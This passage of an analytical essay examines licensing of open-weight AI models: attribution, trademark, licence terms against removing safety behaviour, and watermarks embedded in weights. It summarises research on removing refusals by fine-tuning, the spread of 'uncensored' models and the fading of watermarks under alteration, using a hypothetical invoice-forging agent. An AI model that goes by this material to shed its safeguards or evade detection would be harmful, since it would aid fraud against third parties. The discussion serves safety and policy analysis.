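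Developers seem content with the trade. Dolan lists 19 NVIDIA models under OpenMDW-1.1, including some from the Nemotron family, as well as models from Arcee AI and Poolside. NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement had required some distributors to include a specific attribution line. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), NVIDIA plans to use the simpler OpenMDW-1.1 for future releases in four of its model families.

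### Who gains from compulsory credit

Fairness is the simplest reason to require credit. Moonshot gave away weights that went into a product reportedly earning $2 billion a year, and asked in return for a name to be shown on screen. Moonshot's quarter of the computing surely deserves a mention, even though Cursor could reply that it did the other three quarters. Computing is also a poor measure of Moonshot's contribution, since Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 for abilities that Moonshot had already paid to develop.

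The argument applies equally to the people whose data went into the model. Jewitt and colleagues found 58 cases in which a model used a dataset with a complete licence notice, but the dataset's copyright line was kept in only 16 of them. A developer that insists on credit for itself while dropping its data suppliers' names is asking for special treatment.

Users' need for information is a better reason to require credit, but it calls for different terms. VentureBeat advises companies to ask which base models their suppliers use, for security and legal compliance. Moonshot's thresholds don't fit this purpose. A tool that serves forty hospitals and earns $300,000 a month wouldn't have to give credit under the Kimi licence, although a faulty order matters as much to those hospitals as to a larger company's customers. The thresholds exempt small businesses from this requirement. They also put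 the brand where most people will see it, so they make more sense as advertising.

Credits also accumulate when a model is built from several others. *RAI-3.0-R1-VECTOR* describes a model that TylorShine made by subtracting the weights of DeepSeek V3 from those of Rakuten AI 3.0, which left roughly what Rakuten's training had changed, and adding the difference to DeepSeek R1. The model's page names all three sources in three lines of metadata, which is a fuller account of its origins than Rakuten's own page gives for Rakuten AI 3.0. Crediting three sources this way takes almost no effort, and software can read the credits.

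Giving credit is more of a burden when it must appear on a screen or in an advertisement. The University of California released software under a version of the BSD licence that required advertisements to credit the university. Other programmers copied the clause and put in their own names. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, counted 75 such sentences in a 1997 version of the NetBSD operating system. The university dropped its clause in 1999. Naming rules become unworkable sooner, because if Larkfield and the stranger who made the Spanish version both required any derivative's name to start with theirs, Dunmore could not obey both.

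### When the developer wants its name off

A naming rule can also hurt the developer that wrote it. If Larkfield copied Meta's rule, Brack would have to call its stripped model something like Porter Quartermaster. Renaming the model would protect Larkfield's reputation, but Larkfield's own licence would forbid it. Meta already has this problem. Hugging Face hosts a model called Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored. The name begins with Meta's brand, as the licence requires, and "Uncensored" means that someone has removed Meta's restrictions.

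Moonshot's clause creates a milder version of the problem because it requires only the model's name, even when the product runs a derivative. If Cursor had complied, programmers would have seen "Kimi K2.5" in the editor while using a model Cursor had heavily altered, and they might have blamed Moonshot for Cursor's mistakes.

The standard Creative Commons attribution licence handles this better. People who share an altered work must say that they changed it, and if the creator asks, they must remove the credit as far as is reasonably practicable. Larkfield could adopt both rules, with one adjustment for the hospitals' sake. It should be able to have its brand removed from the screen and the product's name, but the documentation should still state that the product is derived from Porter.

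Trademark law already covers part of this. It protects names and logos that identify a product's maker, and Larkfield could use it against Brack even if nobody owns the weights and Brack never agreed to a licence. In the United States, Larkfield would have to show that people are likely to be confused about whether it made, sponsored or approved the product. Brack's name for the product, "Porter by Larkfield", would plainly meet that test. Confusion among the suppliers who receive the model's emails might count as well as confusion among the hospitals that buy it, since some American courts consider people who come across a product after the sale.

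Brack could still truthfully say that it made Quartermaster from Porter, as long as it used no more of the name than it needed and did not suggest that Larkfield approved.

It is harder to say when an altered product may keep its maker's name. In 1947 the US Supreme Court let a business sell reconditioned Champion spark plugs under the Champion name if they were clearly marked as repaired or used. It added that some repairs might be so extensive that the original name would be wrong even with such a label. By that reasoning, a compressed copy of Porter could probably be called "Porter, compressed by Dunmore", but a version that no longer refuses to forge invoices might need a new name. European Union law goes a little further and lets a trademark owner oppose further sales under the mark once someone has changed or impaired the goods. That comes close to an integrity claim, but Brack could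 satisfy it by removing the name without changing the model.

A licence that forces everyone to use a trademark can put the trademark at risk. Under American law, trademark owners must control the quality of what others sell under their marks, or they may lose them. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Freecycle Network, a charity for giving away unwanted goods, had abandoned its trademarks by letting local groups use its name with little supervision. Meta requires people who use the Llama name to follow its brand guidelines, but it does not inspect each derivative before release. Larkfield would be safer if it let Dunmore describe where the model came from and reserved the name Porter for versions it had tested.

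None of this would have helped Moonshot, which complained, as Fox did against Dastar, that its name was missing. OpenMDW-1.1 fits this division fairly well. It uses a notice to preserve credit, and since it does not mention trademarks, it gives no express permission to sell a derivative under the developer's brand.

Trademark law also places more of the work and expense on the developer. Larkfield would have to register "Porter" in each country that matters to it, watch for misuse and pay lawyers to object. Jane Friedman's dispute with Amazon showed that registration is worth having even where the law does not require it. Dunmore would only have to choose a different name and describe the model's origin accurately.

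## Removing safety behaviour, and the licence terms against it

Trademark law can keep Larkfield's name off Quartermaster, but it doesn't protect the people who pay the forged invoices. The rule in Larkfield's licence against training away the refusal might protect them. How much protection such a term can give depends partly on how people already modify released models.

### Thousands of altered models

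For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), eight researchers at the AI security firm 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. They used 55 search terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 candidate pages, which OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted into categories, rejecting 30 per cent as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026.

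These figures give only a rough idea of the scale. Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against human judgments, so its error rate is unknown. The researchers counted pages rather than distinct sets of weights, so a model that someone uploaded twice counts twice. But they did not search other model-sharing sites and could not see private copies.

At least 1,055 accounts had published an original, and 61 per cent of those had published only one. Late in 2025 someone released a program that automated most of the work, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The alterations mostly work as intended. 10a Labs cites Sokhansanj, who catalogued 8,608 such models in 2025 and reported that altered models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests.

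### Why copies outlast a takedown

The repackaged copies are mostly compressed versions that run on an ordinary computer, made in much the same way as Dunmore's quantized Porter Clinical. Each original has an average of 2.4 repackaged copies. If Hugging Face deletes Quartermaster from Brack's account, the compressed versions stay up under the accounts of the people who made them, in several file formats and often on other sites, and people can still download them without Brack's page.

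Three accounts made 52 per cent of these copies, and the largest takes requests from the public. 10a Labs therefore expects action against the main redistributors to affect supply more than action against the people who alter the models. That is plausible, but one of the three accounts has already disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it had published, and 10a Labs reports that those models still circulate elsewhere, without saying how many. Closing another of the three would also remove many ordinary models, because its owner has converted more than 26,000 models and the altered ones are an incidental part of that work.

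10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an altered model. It classed 411, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that is possible only without the safeguards. The others could serve harmless or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37 per cent.

The 25 per cent is a share of published applications and doesn't measure how many people run them, so a fraud tool with no users counts as much as a popular chatbot. Nobody checked these classifications by hand.

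The number of new applications started to climb in mid-2025, months before the surge in altered models. 10a Labs links the growth to a site that lets people install a model with a single command. If convenience matters more than supply, preventing one more alteration achieves little when people can already install hundreds of similar models this way. Preventing the alteration of a model like Porter would achieve more if no altered model could yet do the same work.

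### Twenty-one models and nine alterations

Larkfield would have less need of a licence term if it could build safeguards that survived alteration. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how close developers are to doing so. The researchers altered 21 open-weight models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, in nine ways. Two were harmless fine-tuning of the sort an honest downstream developer might do, and seven were attempts to defeat the safeguards. For each model and alteration, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result.

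The researchers counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that agrees to every request but answers with nonsense is of little use to a criminal. Without this limit, the settings that made one model look most harmful also cut its test score from 59 per cent to 18 per cent.

Hossain and colleagues measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a published method. A second language model takes each harmful request and its answer, classifies whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and convincing it is. The score is *h* = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c*)/2, where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the ratings *s* (specific) and *c* (convincing) run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores 0. A vague answer with *s* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.5 scores 0.375, and a specific, convincing one scores close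 to 1. A model's overall score is its average across all the requests.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the alteration that affected them most. Among models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defences, each model's worst score was between 0.86 and 0.90. Greater size did not help. In a smaller trial, a model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93. One of the 21 had scored 0.64 before anyone altered it, so a rule against removing its safeguards would not have protected much.

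Five of the models had extra defences that researchers had designed to resist tampering. The most effective defence lowered the worst score by 0.12. But even before any tampering, the model with this defence scored only about 18 per cent on the knowledge test, compared with about 45 per cent for the same model without it, a loss few developers would accept.

The two kinds of harmless fine-tuning also raised the harmfulness scores, with little loss of ability, so Dunmore's hospital records could have weakened Porter's refusals. Some defences worked better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and 2 per cent harmful data. In one model, a defence tuned for that attack cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. A developer may therefore be able to protect its safeguards from a careless downstream developer well before it can protect them from a determined one.

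Hossain and colleagues tested models' answers to written requests, and none of the models had money to spend. It is not known whether habits such as Porter's spending check survive alteration better than refusals do, but there is no obvious reason why they should.

### Keeping knowledge out of a model

Training away a model's refusals lets it use knowledge it already had. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. They removed documents on certain biological topics from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves.

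Their filter began with a list of suspicious terms. The strict version removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. For a later stage, they also tried a milder version that passed suspicious documents to a small AI classifier and kept those it labelled harmless. The whole process used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training. The filtered models knew much less than an unfiltered model about the forbidden topics and did about as well on everything else the researchers tested.

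O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier defences. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the main rival defence. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls data filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

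The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run it could easily run it for longer. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. The biology texts and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

The filtered models could also use forbidden information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. A second defence, applied after training, made this harder, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the information. This is a serious weakness for an autonomous model like Porter, since much of its job is searching for information and acting on it.

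Filtering the training data would not have preserved Porter's refusal. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. Any model that can write a genuine invoice has the knowledge to write a false one, and Larkfield could not delete every invoice from the training data and still sell a purchasing agent. Nor would removing any set of documents make a model request approval before it spends money.

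The experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions, so the results may not apply to a model as capable as Porter. Filtering also removes knowledge for every user, so a hospital laboratory with a good reason to need the missing biology can't restore it.

### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

A developer can use its licence to forbid people from removing a safeguard, even if it cannot stop them. NVIDIA introduced such a term, softened it, and then left it out of its newer licences.

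Two earlier NVIDIA licences did not forbid the removal of safeguards. In a licence of 10 November, NVIDIA (2023) required people who changed its models to mark the modified files prominently, so that nobody would mistake them for the originals. The first Open Model License, which NVIDIA (2024) issued on 14 June, prohibited unlawful uses, such as illegal surveillance and harassment.

By 6 January 2025 the licence had a stricter rule. According to the page for NVIDIA's *Cosmos 1.0 Guardrail*, a user's rights end automatically if they "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a safety guardrail in the model. The Cosmos models generate video for developing robots and other machines. Their guardrail consists of separate components: a list of blocked words, a filter for unsafe frames and a program that blurs faces. It is fairly easy to tell whether someone has switched off a face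 blur.

The clause is much harder to apply to behaviour that a developer has trained into the weights, because it does not require intent and "reduce the efficacy of" could cover a slight weakening. If Larkfield had copied the clause, and training on Dunmore's hospital records had made Porter a little more willing to forge invoices, Dunmore would have lost its rights to the model without knowing it. The TamperBench results suggest that this would happen to many honest developers.

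NVIDIA (2025) kept the same wording in the version of 28 April. In the version of 24 October, NVIDIA (2025) added an exception, so that rights end only if someone weakens a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". Under that wording, Dunmore could replace Porter's refusal with a separate program that compares every invoice with an order. This is an improvement for people who adapt models, though they have to guess how similar the replacement must be. It doesn't help a developer that has weakened a safeguard by accident, because that developer doesn't know it needs a replacement.

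NVIDIA soon followed the licence containing the exception with newer ones. On 15 December, NVIDIA (2025) published a licence for its Nemotron models that has no guardrail clause and grants permission irrevocably. The Open Model Agreement that NVIDIA released on 2 April 2026 also has no guardrail clause, and it omits the October licence's requirement that people use the models consistently with the company's "Trustworthy AI" terms. NVIDIA gives no reason for these changes in the licences themselves.

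The clause still applies to some models. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), an overview of the Nemotron family, lists at least six licences in use, including the older one, but the newest models come under the permissive OpenMDW-1.1. On its page for the Cosmos models, NVIDIA still warns users about bypassing guardrails. So it now forbids people to strip safeguards from a video generator, but not from its newest Nemotron models, which it builds for agents that carry out long tasks in many steps.

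### Restricting what people do with a model

Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, restrict how a model may be used. The open versions let anyone alter and share a model, but they forbid certain uses and require anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to bind the next recipient to the same restrictions. The language model BLOOM and the image model Stable Diffusion were both released under RAILs in 2022. Stable Diffusion's forbidden uses include exploiting children, harassing people and spreading falsehoods to harm someone.

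Under a RAIL with a ban on fraud, Brack could have published Quartermaster as long as it passed the ban on to users, and only a clerk who used the model to forge an invoice would have broken the licence. Under NVIDIA's clause, Brack would have been in breach before any clerk forged an invoice.

The RAIL approach is attractive because it targets the harmful act and leaves researchers and other downstream developers free to change the model. However, Larkfield can see Brack's public download page but not what a clerk does on a private computer. The best practical reason for a rule about alteration is that a developer can find a breach before the harm occurs and prove it by testing the published model.

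Lists of forbidden uses can also be too broad. Stable Diffusion's list bans giving medical advice and interpreting medical results. If Porter had the same list, Dunmore might break the licence by selling a version that summarises patients' records, even if Dunmore had kept every safeguard and tested the product with doctors. The integrity rule would permit that product.

Stable Diffusion's original licence also required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. A similar term would help repairs reach downloaded copies, which Larkfield can't update itself. But it would also require hospitals to give up a version they had tested whenever Larkfield published a new one, even if Larkfield had changed it for its own commercial reasons.

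### Testing the safety argument

The safety argument for integrity terms is that they let a developer object on behalf of people harmed by a modified model. Brack gains by distributing Quartermaster, while the people who pay forged invoices lose money. They can't negotiate with Brack, and most will never have heard of it. Larkfield knows how the model should behave and can tell when someone has removed the refusal, so it is well placed to object.

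This is persuasive for Quartermaster, since it is hard to think of a good reason to give the general public a purchasing agent that forges invoices. But an insurer's fraud department might want a private copy that forges them, because it needs thousands of realistic forgeries to train a detector. A hospital pharmacy might need a model that will discuss lethal doses. NVIDIA's October exception could help the pharmacy, which could replace a blanket refusal with a check on who is asking. It is less clear what would count as a similar guardrail for the insurer, which needs the model to forge invoices.

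NVIDIA's clause creates a more general problem for safety researchers, because neither version makes an exception for research. Hossain and colleagues could find out how well safeguards hold only by trying to break them, and the Singapore Consensus lists deliberately retraining a model for harm, as a test before release, among its research priorities. An outside tester who did either to a Cosmos model could lose the right to use it. University researchers whose employers check licence terms are the most likely to worry about this.

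A developer could solve much of this by forbidding people to distribute altered models but allowing private changes. The insurer and most researchers would then have nothing to fear from the licence. Researchers who want others to check their results would still need some way to share altered weights, perhaps with named colleagues who agree not to publish them.

It is harder to show that such a term would stop anyone. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, forbids intentionally removing the model's safety measures. Yet Llama models account for 52 per cent of the altered models that 10a Labs traced to a known Western base. Some of these probably derive from earlier Llama versions without the rule, and 10a Labs did not compare licences. The rule did not end the practice, but the practice might have been more common without it. A better test would compare how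 often people alter similar models under different licences.

A licence is more likely to deter a company than an anonymous hobbyist. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an altered version of a Mistral model for its own paid service, after which other people made 73 repackaged copies. A company with customers and a bank account has reason to care about a licence, even one of doubtful validity, and stopping this company would also have prevented the copies. An anonymous hobbyist who publishes one altered model and never returns has much less to lose.

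The term also protects third parties only for as long as the developer wants it to, because the developer can waive it. NVIDIA left its clause out of later licences without asking anyone who might be affected, as it was entitled to do. Its Cosmos page invites people to request a custom licence, and NVIDIA would be free to grant one without the clause.

A term that Larkfield could defend on safety grounds would therefore be narrower than NVIDIA's. It would forbid anyone to distribute a version of Porter that they know will forge invoices, but allow private testing. Brack would break that rule, but Dunmore would not, because it weakened the refusal by accident. To address accidents, Larkfield could ask people who publish a derivative to test the main safeguards and report the results. Dunmore would have to run the tests, but Larkfield could make that easier by publishing them with the weights.

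### R1 1776 and the choice of what to protect

So far it has been easy to say which behaviour deserves protection, because few people would defend forging invoices. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025 under the MIT licence, is a harder case. It avoided many questions that are politically sensitive in China, or answered them with the government's position. A month later the American search company Perplexity published a version retrained to answer such questions, named R1 1776 after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

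Perplexity said its experts had identified about 300 censored topics. In one of its examples, R1 was asked how Taiwanese independence might affect NVIDIA's share price and replied with the Chinese government's view of Taiwan. Perplexity also reported that the new model did about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning tests.

DeepSeek's licence allowed all this. If it had contained NVIDIA's clause of January 2025, DeepSeek could have called R1's evasions a safety guardrail, and Perplexity would then have lost its rights to the model for making it more informative. DeepSeek could have supported that label by citing a Chinese technical standard for public AI services, which lists violations of "core socialist values" among the main safety risks. Chinese rules require these services to uphold those values.

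Netanel's argument about authors' autonomy would not help DeepSeek much more. If DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid certain topics because the law required it, the model's silence may reflect the state's choice, not DeepSeek's. Perplexity also announced the change and renamed the model, so nobody had reason to think DeepSeek had changed its position on Taiwan.

Leaving the decision to the downstream developer doesn't work either, because Brack can describe a refusal to forge invoices as censorship. People who share altered models already call both models that will discuss forbidden politics and models that will help with fraud "uncensored".

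Asking who gets hurt when the behaviour is removed is more useful than relying on what either developer calls a safeguard, and it separates the two models. If R1 1776 describes the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the reader gets an answer and no stranger loses money. Quartermaster also gives its user what they asked for, but someone else loses money as a result.

A Chinese official could reply that political information threatens public order and so does harm strangers. Democracies disagree about hate speech and election falsehoods, which do real harm to others, though people dispute how serious it is. A cautious developer would therefore limit its integrity terms to conduct that is a crime almost everywhere, such as fraud, sexual abuse of children or building weapons of mass destruction. A broader private licence would let one company, or the government that regulates it, settle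 political questions for users in other countries.

Perplexity's version is not neutral either, since its own experts decided which topics counted as censored. Other developers make similar choices before release, when no integrity claim can arise. NVIDIA (2026) reports that some of the models it used to generate training data for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning occasionally favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives, and that it used keyword filters to remove such examples. Most people would probably approve, but a strict integrity term would have prevented anyone downstream from revising NVIDIA's decision.

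DeepSeek might still have one reasonable complaint, that Perplexity's retraining could have accidentally weakened refusals unrelated to Chinese politics, such as a refusal to help with fraud. Tests of mathematics and reasoning would not reveal this. A requirement to test those refusals and publish the results would deal with the problem without giving DeepSeek a veto over what the model may say about Taiwan.

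## Watermarks built into released models

Larkfield can enforce a licence or a trade mark only if it knows that someone is using Porter. Brack can delete the name at the foot of an email, but a watermark would be in the wording itself, where a detector could find it without access to the model.

### Why the generating software is the wrong place

A language model writes one token at a time, using its weights to score every token in its vocabulary. A separate program, the sampler, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. A company that runs a model on its own servers controls the sampler, so it can add a watermark there by making the sampler favour some tokens over others. Google does this with SynthID.

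Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that a watermark added by the sampler fails for open-weight models, because people who download the weights choose their own sampler. The usual programs for running open models don't contain Larkfield's watermark, so Porter's text would be unmarked even if Brack did nothing to avoid the mark. Larkfield therefore has to change the weights so that an ordinary sampler produces marked text.

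### Green lists

The best-known way to mark text is a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Larkfield would first choose a secret key, which is a large number. Before each new token, a program combines the key with the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into two parts. The split looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it. One part, often a quarter of the vocabulary, is the green list. The program adds a fixed amount, *δ*, to the score of every green token, and the sampler then draws a token as usual.

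With *δ* = 2, a green token's odds against any token off the green list rise by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4. If all tokens were otherwise equally likely, the model would pick a green one 71 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent. The effect is smaller in real sentences, where some tokens are much more likely than others. When a letter ends with "Yours", for example, the model may give "sincerely" a probability so close to 1 that a small bonus for other words hardly changes the result.

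The detector needs the key and the text, but not the user's request. It rebuilds the green list at each position, counts the green tokens and compares the count with what chance would produce:

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

Here *T* is the number of tokens checked, *G* is the number that are green, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Someone writing without the key should use about *γT* green tokens on average. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually is from that average, so *z* is the number of standard deviations by which *G* exceeds *γT*.

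In a 200-token email with *γ* = 0.25, chance would produce about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the detector counts 80, then *z* = 30/6.1 ≈ 4.9, and fewer than one unmarked text in 100,000 would score that high. If it counts 58, then *z* = 8/6.1 ≈ 1.3, and about one unmarked text in ten would score that high, so Larkfield could not conclude anything.

Short texts give weaker evidence. A 40-token note with the same share of green tokens as the first email has 16 green tokens, compared with the 10 expected by chance, so its *z* is only about 2.2.

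Larkfield has to choose the threshold of *z* at which the detector flags a text. The true positive rate is the share of marked texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts it flags. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of about 1 per cent, and a 200-token email would need 65 green tokens to reach it. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, 61 would be enough. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a true positive rate should be reported with its false positive rate.

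Even a 1 per cent false positive rate can be too high. Suppose an investigator checks 10,000 emails, 100 of them written by Porter, with a detector that catches 92 per cent of marked texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 92 of Porter's emails and 99 that Porter did not write.

### Putting the mark into the weights

Larkfield could train Porter to favour green tokens with any sampler. It would run the original model with a marking sampler and train a copy to reproduce the resulting probabilities. The copy usually learns the pattern imperfectly, so it loses some of the signal.

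Editing the weights directly takes less computation. GaussMark uses a secret key to generate small random changes to a chosen set of weights, and the detector measures how closely a text fits those changes. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) adds a round of training that rewards the model for text with a stronger signal. In 200-token news passages from two models, this raised detection from 71–79 per cent to 96–98 per cent, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. With either method, the developer can set that rate exactly, because the key is random and nobody writing an unmarked text has seen it.

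*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) edits only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores. The edit approximates 254 green lists, and the internal state determines which apply at each step. It is designed so that sentences with similar meanings use similar lists, which helps the mark survive rewording. After another model paraphrased the text, the detector still found 91 per cent of passages from one marked model and 79 per cent from a second.

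Several of OpenStamp's lists can be partly active at once, so counting green tokens misses some of the evidence. Its detector instead compares the text's probability under the marked weights with its probability under the original weights. In one comparison, this detector found every marked passage, while counting found 86 per cent of them. But the score of an unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it, so the detector has no guaranteed false positive rate. Larkfield would also have to keep the original weights secret, so it could not use OpenStamp on a model it had already released.

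### How long the mark lasts

Anything that changes a model's weights may weaken a watermark inside them. Gloaguen and colleagues put four published watermarking schemes and a variant of their own into a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. They altered the marked models in ways common on Hugging Face and had each altered model write 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table gives the percentage of passages detected at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Both fine-tuning columns show results after 500 training steps that updated all the weights.

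| Scheme | Unaltered | Compressed to 4 bits | Merged equally with the unmarked original | Fine-tuned on web text | Fine-tuned on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained green lists | 99 | 98 | 50 | 35 | 75 |
| Trained green lists, selected weights only | 99 | 99 | 59 | 34 | 87 |
| Trained secret number sequence | 81 | 77 | 15 | 9 | 18 |
| GaussMark | 99 | 97 | 68 | 48 | 69 |
| Extra component in the last layer | 98 | 99 | 93 | 24 | 67 |

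Compression barely damaged the watermarks, but fine-tuning on web text made every scheme useless in practice. At this setting, a detector that flagged passages at random would catch 5 per cent of watermarked passages, so 9 per cent is barely better than chance. Even GaussMark missed more than half. The scheme that survived merging best needs a component that common model designs lack, so it is easy to spot.

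Fine-tuning on mathematics appears to damage the mark less partly because the researchers searched for it in news-like text. The mark faded much more in mathematical text. Dunmore trained Porter on hospital purchasing records, so the mark would probably fade fastest in purchasing emails, the texts a supplier would want to check.

This pattern makes sense because compression is meant to preserve a model's outputs, while training on ordinary text, which contains green tokens only at the rate of chance, moves the model back towards ordinary word choices. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the mark lasted when they fine-tuned a model on marked text instead.

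A watermark survives later training somewhat better if the model is first trained on more marked text. When Gloaguen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, older model, on about 9 billion tokens of marked text instead of 40 million, detection after 500 steps of further training on web text rose from 87 to 97 per cent. Doing this with a model of Porter's size would be expensive. The main experiment covered one fairly small model and left out reinforcement learning, which developers often use to train agents. It also tested merges only between marked models and their unmarked originals, whereas Dunmore merged two descendants of the same marked model.

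In July 2026, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues tested that case in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*. Their method prepares the model for merging while the model learns the green lists. At each training step, a program temporarily blends the model with the unmarked original, using the same kind of weighted average as Dunmore but with a randomly chosen *a*. It then adjusts the model's weights so that the blend also writes marked text.

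Researchers watermarked a Llama model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned one copy for German and another for mathematics, and merged the two by averaging their weights equally. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector identified 73 per cent of the merged model's German passages, compared with 26 per cent for a model that had learned the green lists in the usual way. The rates were 42 and 5 per cent in mathematics, and 47 and 33 per cent in English.

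The method did little to protect the watermark from fine-tuning. German fine-tuning alone cut detection from 99 to 17 per cent in German and from 98 to 34 per cent in English. Merging then restored part of the signal, perhaps because averaging cancels some of the changes made by each round of fine-tuning. Scharff and colleagues did not test models with more than 8 billion weights, long chains of merges or some of the more aggressive merging methods.

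OpenStamp did better in its developers' own tests on two models with about 7 billion weights. In August 2026 Bakshi and colleagues reported that detection stayed at 100 per cent after compression to 8 or 4 bits. They also used LoRA to train the models to follow instructions. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights alone. After this training, the detector still found nearly all the news-like passages, but only 70 per cent of one model's answers to instructions and 45 per cent of the other's. LoRA training on web text steadily weakened the watermark, although it weakened rival watermarks more. Bakshi and colleagues did not test merging or full fine-tuning, which did the most damage in the 2025 study.

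Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) reported worse results in November, in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*. OpenStamp's detector caught between 86 and 95 per cent of passages after 8-bit compression or the zeroing of 30 per cent of the weights. After 500 steps of LoRA training on web text, it caught 29 per cent from a Llama model and 12 per cent from a Mistral one. Their passages had 64 tokens, whereas Bakshi and colleagues used 200, which probably explains part of the difference. Purchasing emails are often short, so the November figures are a better guide for Porter. They did not test merging or full fine-tuning either.

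The detector raised no false alarms on 500 unmarked passages per model, but a true false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent could easily produce the same result. The unmarked models had written all the passages, so the test did not measure how often the detector flags human writing.

Many of the largest open models use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many small networks, called experts. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) trained a green-list preference into a few secretly chosen experts. Across eight models, they detected 92.5 per cent of marked texts on average, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning aimed at weakening the mark, they still detected 60 to 66 per cent.

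None of these experiments fine-tuned a model, then merged it, then compressed it, as Dunmore did with Porter. Larkfield could expect to find its mark in a copy that someone had only compressed, but it would probably fail to detect the mark in a single email from Porter Clinical.

### What a detected mark proves

Suppose a supplier receives a forged invoice, and Larkfield's detector flags the covering email. A model that carries Porter's mark probably wrote the email. A detector can also tell differently marked models apart quite well. Xue and colleagues marked three models separately, and each detector flagged 91 or 92 per cent of its own model's texts but at most 1.3 per cent of the texts from either of the other two.

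A detected watermark does not identify who ran the model. Anyone who downloads Porter can produce marked text, so a marked email is not evidence that Larkfield wrote or approved it. A company that watermarks a hosted model can check its records for the customer who requested a text, but Larkfield has no such records.

A detected watermark doesn't prove that the model is Porter, because a rival's model trained on Porter's outputs can also learn the preference for green tokens. Te Lintelo and colleagues detected about 80 per cent of the texts from models trained this way. This could help Larkfield catch rivals that copy Porter. But a hospital could mistake the detection for proof that it was using Porter and that Larkfield's safety warnings applied.

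An integrity claim needs different evidence, because Larkfield has to show that somebody altered the model. A perfectly durable watermark would appear in text from Porter, a compressed copy and Quartermaster, so Larkfield could not use it to distinguish the version that refuses to forge invoices from the version that agrees. A fragile watermark is hardly better, because fine-tuning Porter is only one reason the mark might be missing from an email. The email may also be too short for the mark to be detected, a clerk may have rewritten it, or a person may have written it without any model.

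The content of a marked text can also suggest that the model was altered. Unaltered Porter refuses to forge invoices, so a marked forgery suggests that someone removed the refusal. But a clerk might instead have tricked the original model into helping. To find out which happened, Larkfield would have to get hold of Brack's model and test how it behaves. A fingerprint could help show that the model descends from Porter, but not whether its safeguards were removed.

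Watermarks are also a poor record of what an agent did. Xue and colleagues watermarked an agent built on a Llama model and detected 82 per cent of its final answers at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, but they did not test the steps it took before answering. When Porter Clinical orders the wrong gloves, the order may contain only a product code, a quantity and an address, and the model can't change the product code to fit its green list. An investigator might find Porter's mark in the emails about the order but not in the order itself. Computer code has a similar problem. Bakshi and colleagues detected only 13 to 20 per cent of Python passages from models that had learned green lists by training, although OpenStamp's own mark did much better.

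### Who can use the mark, and who pays for it

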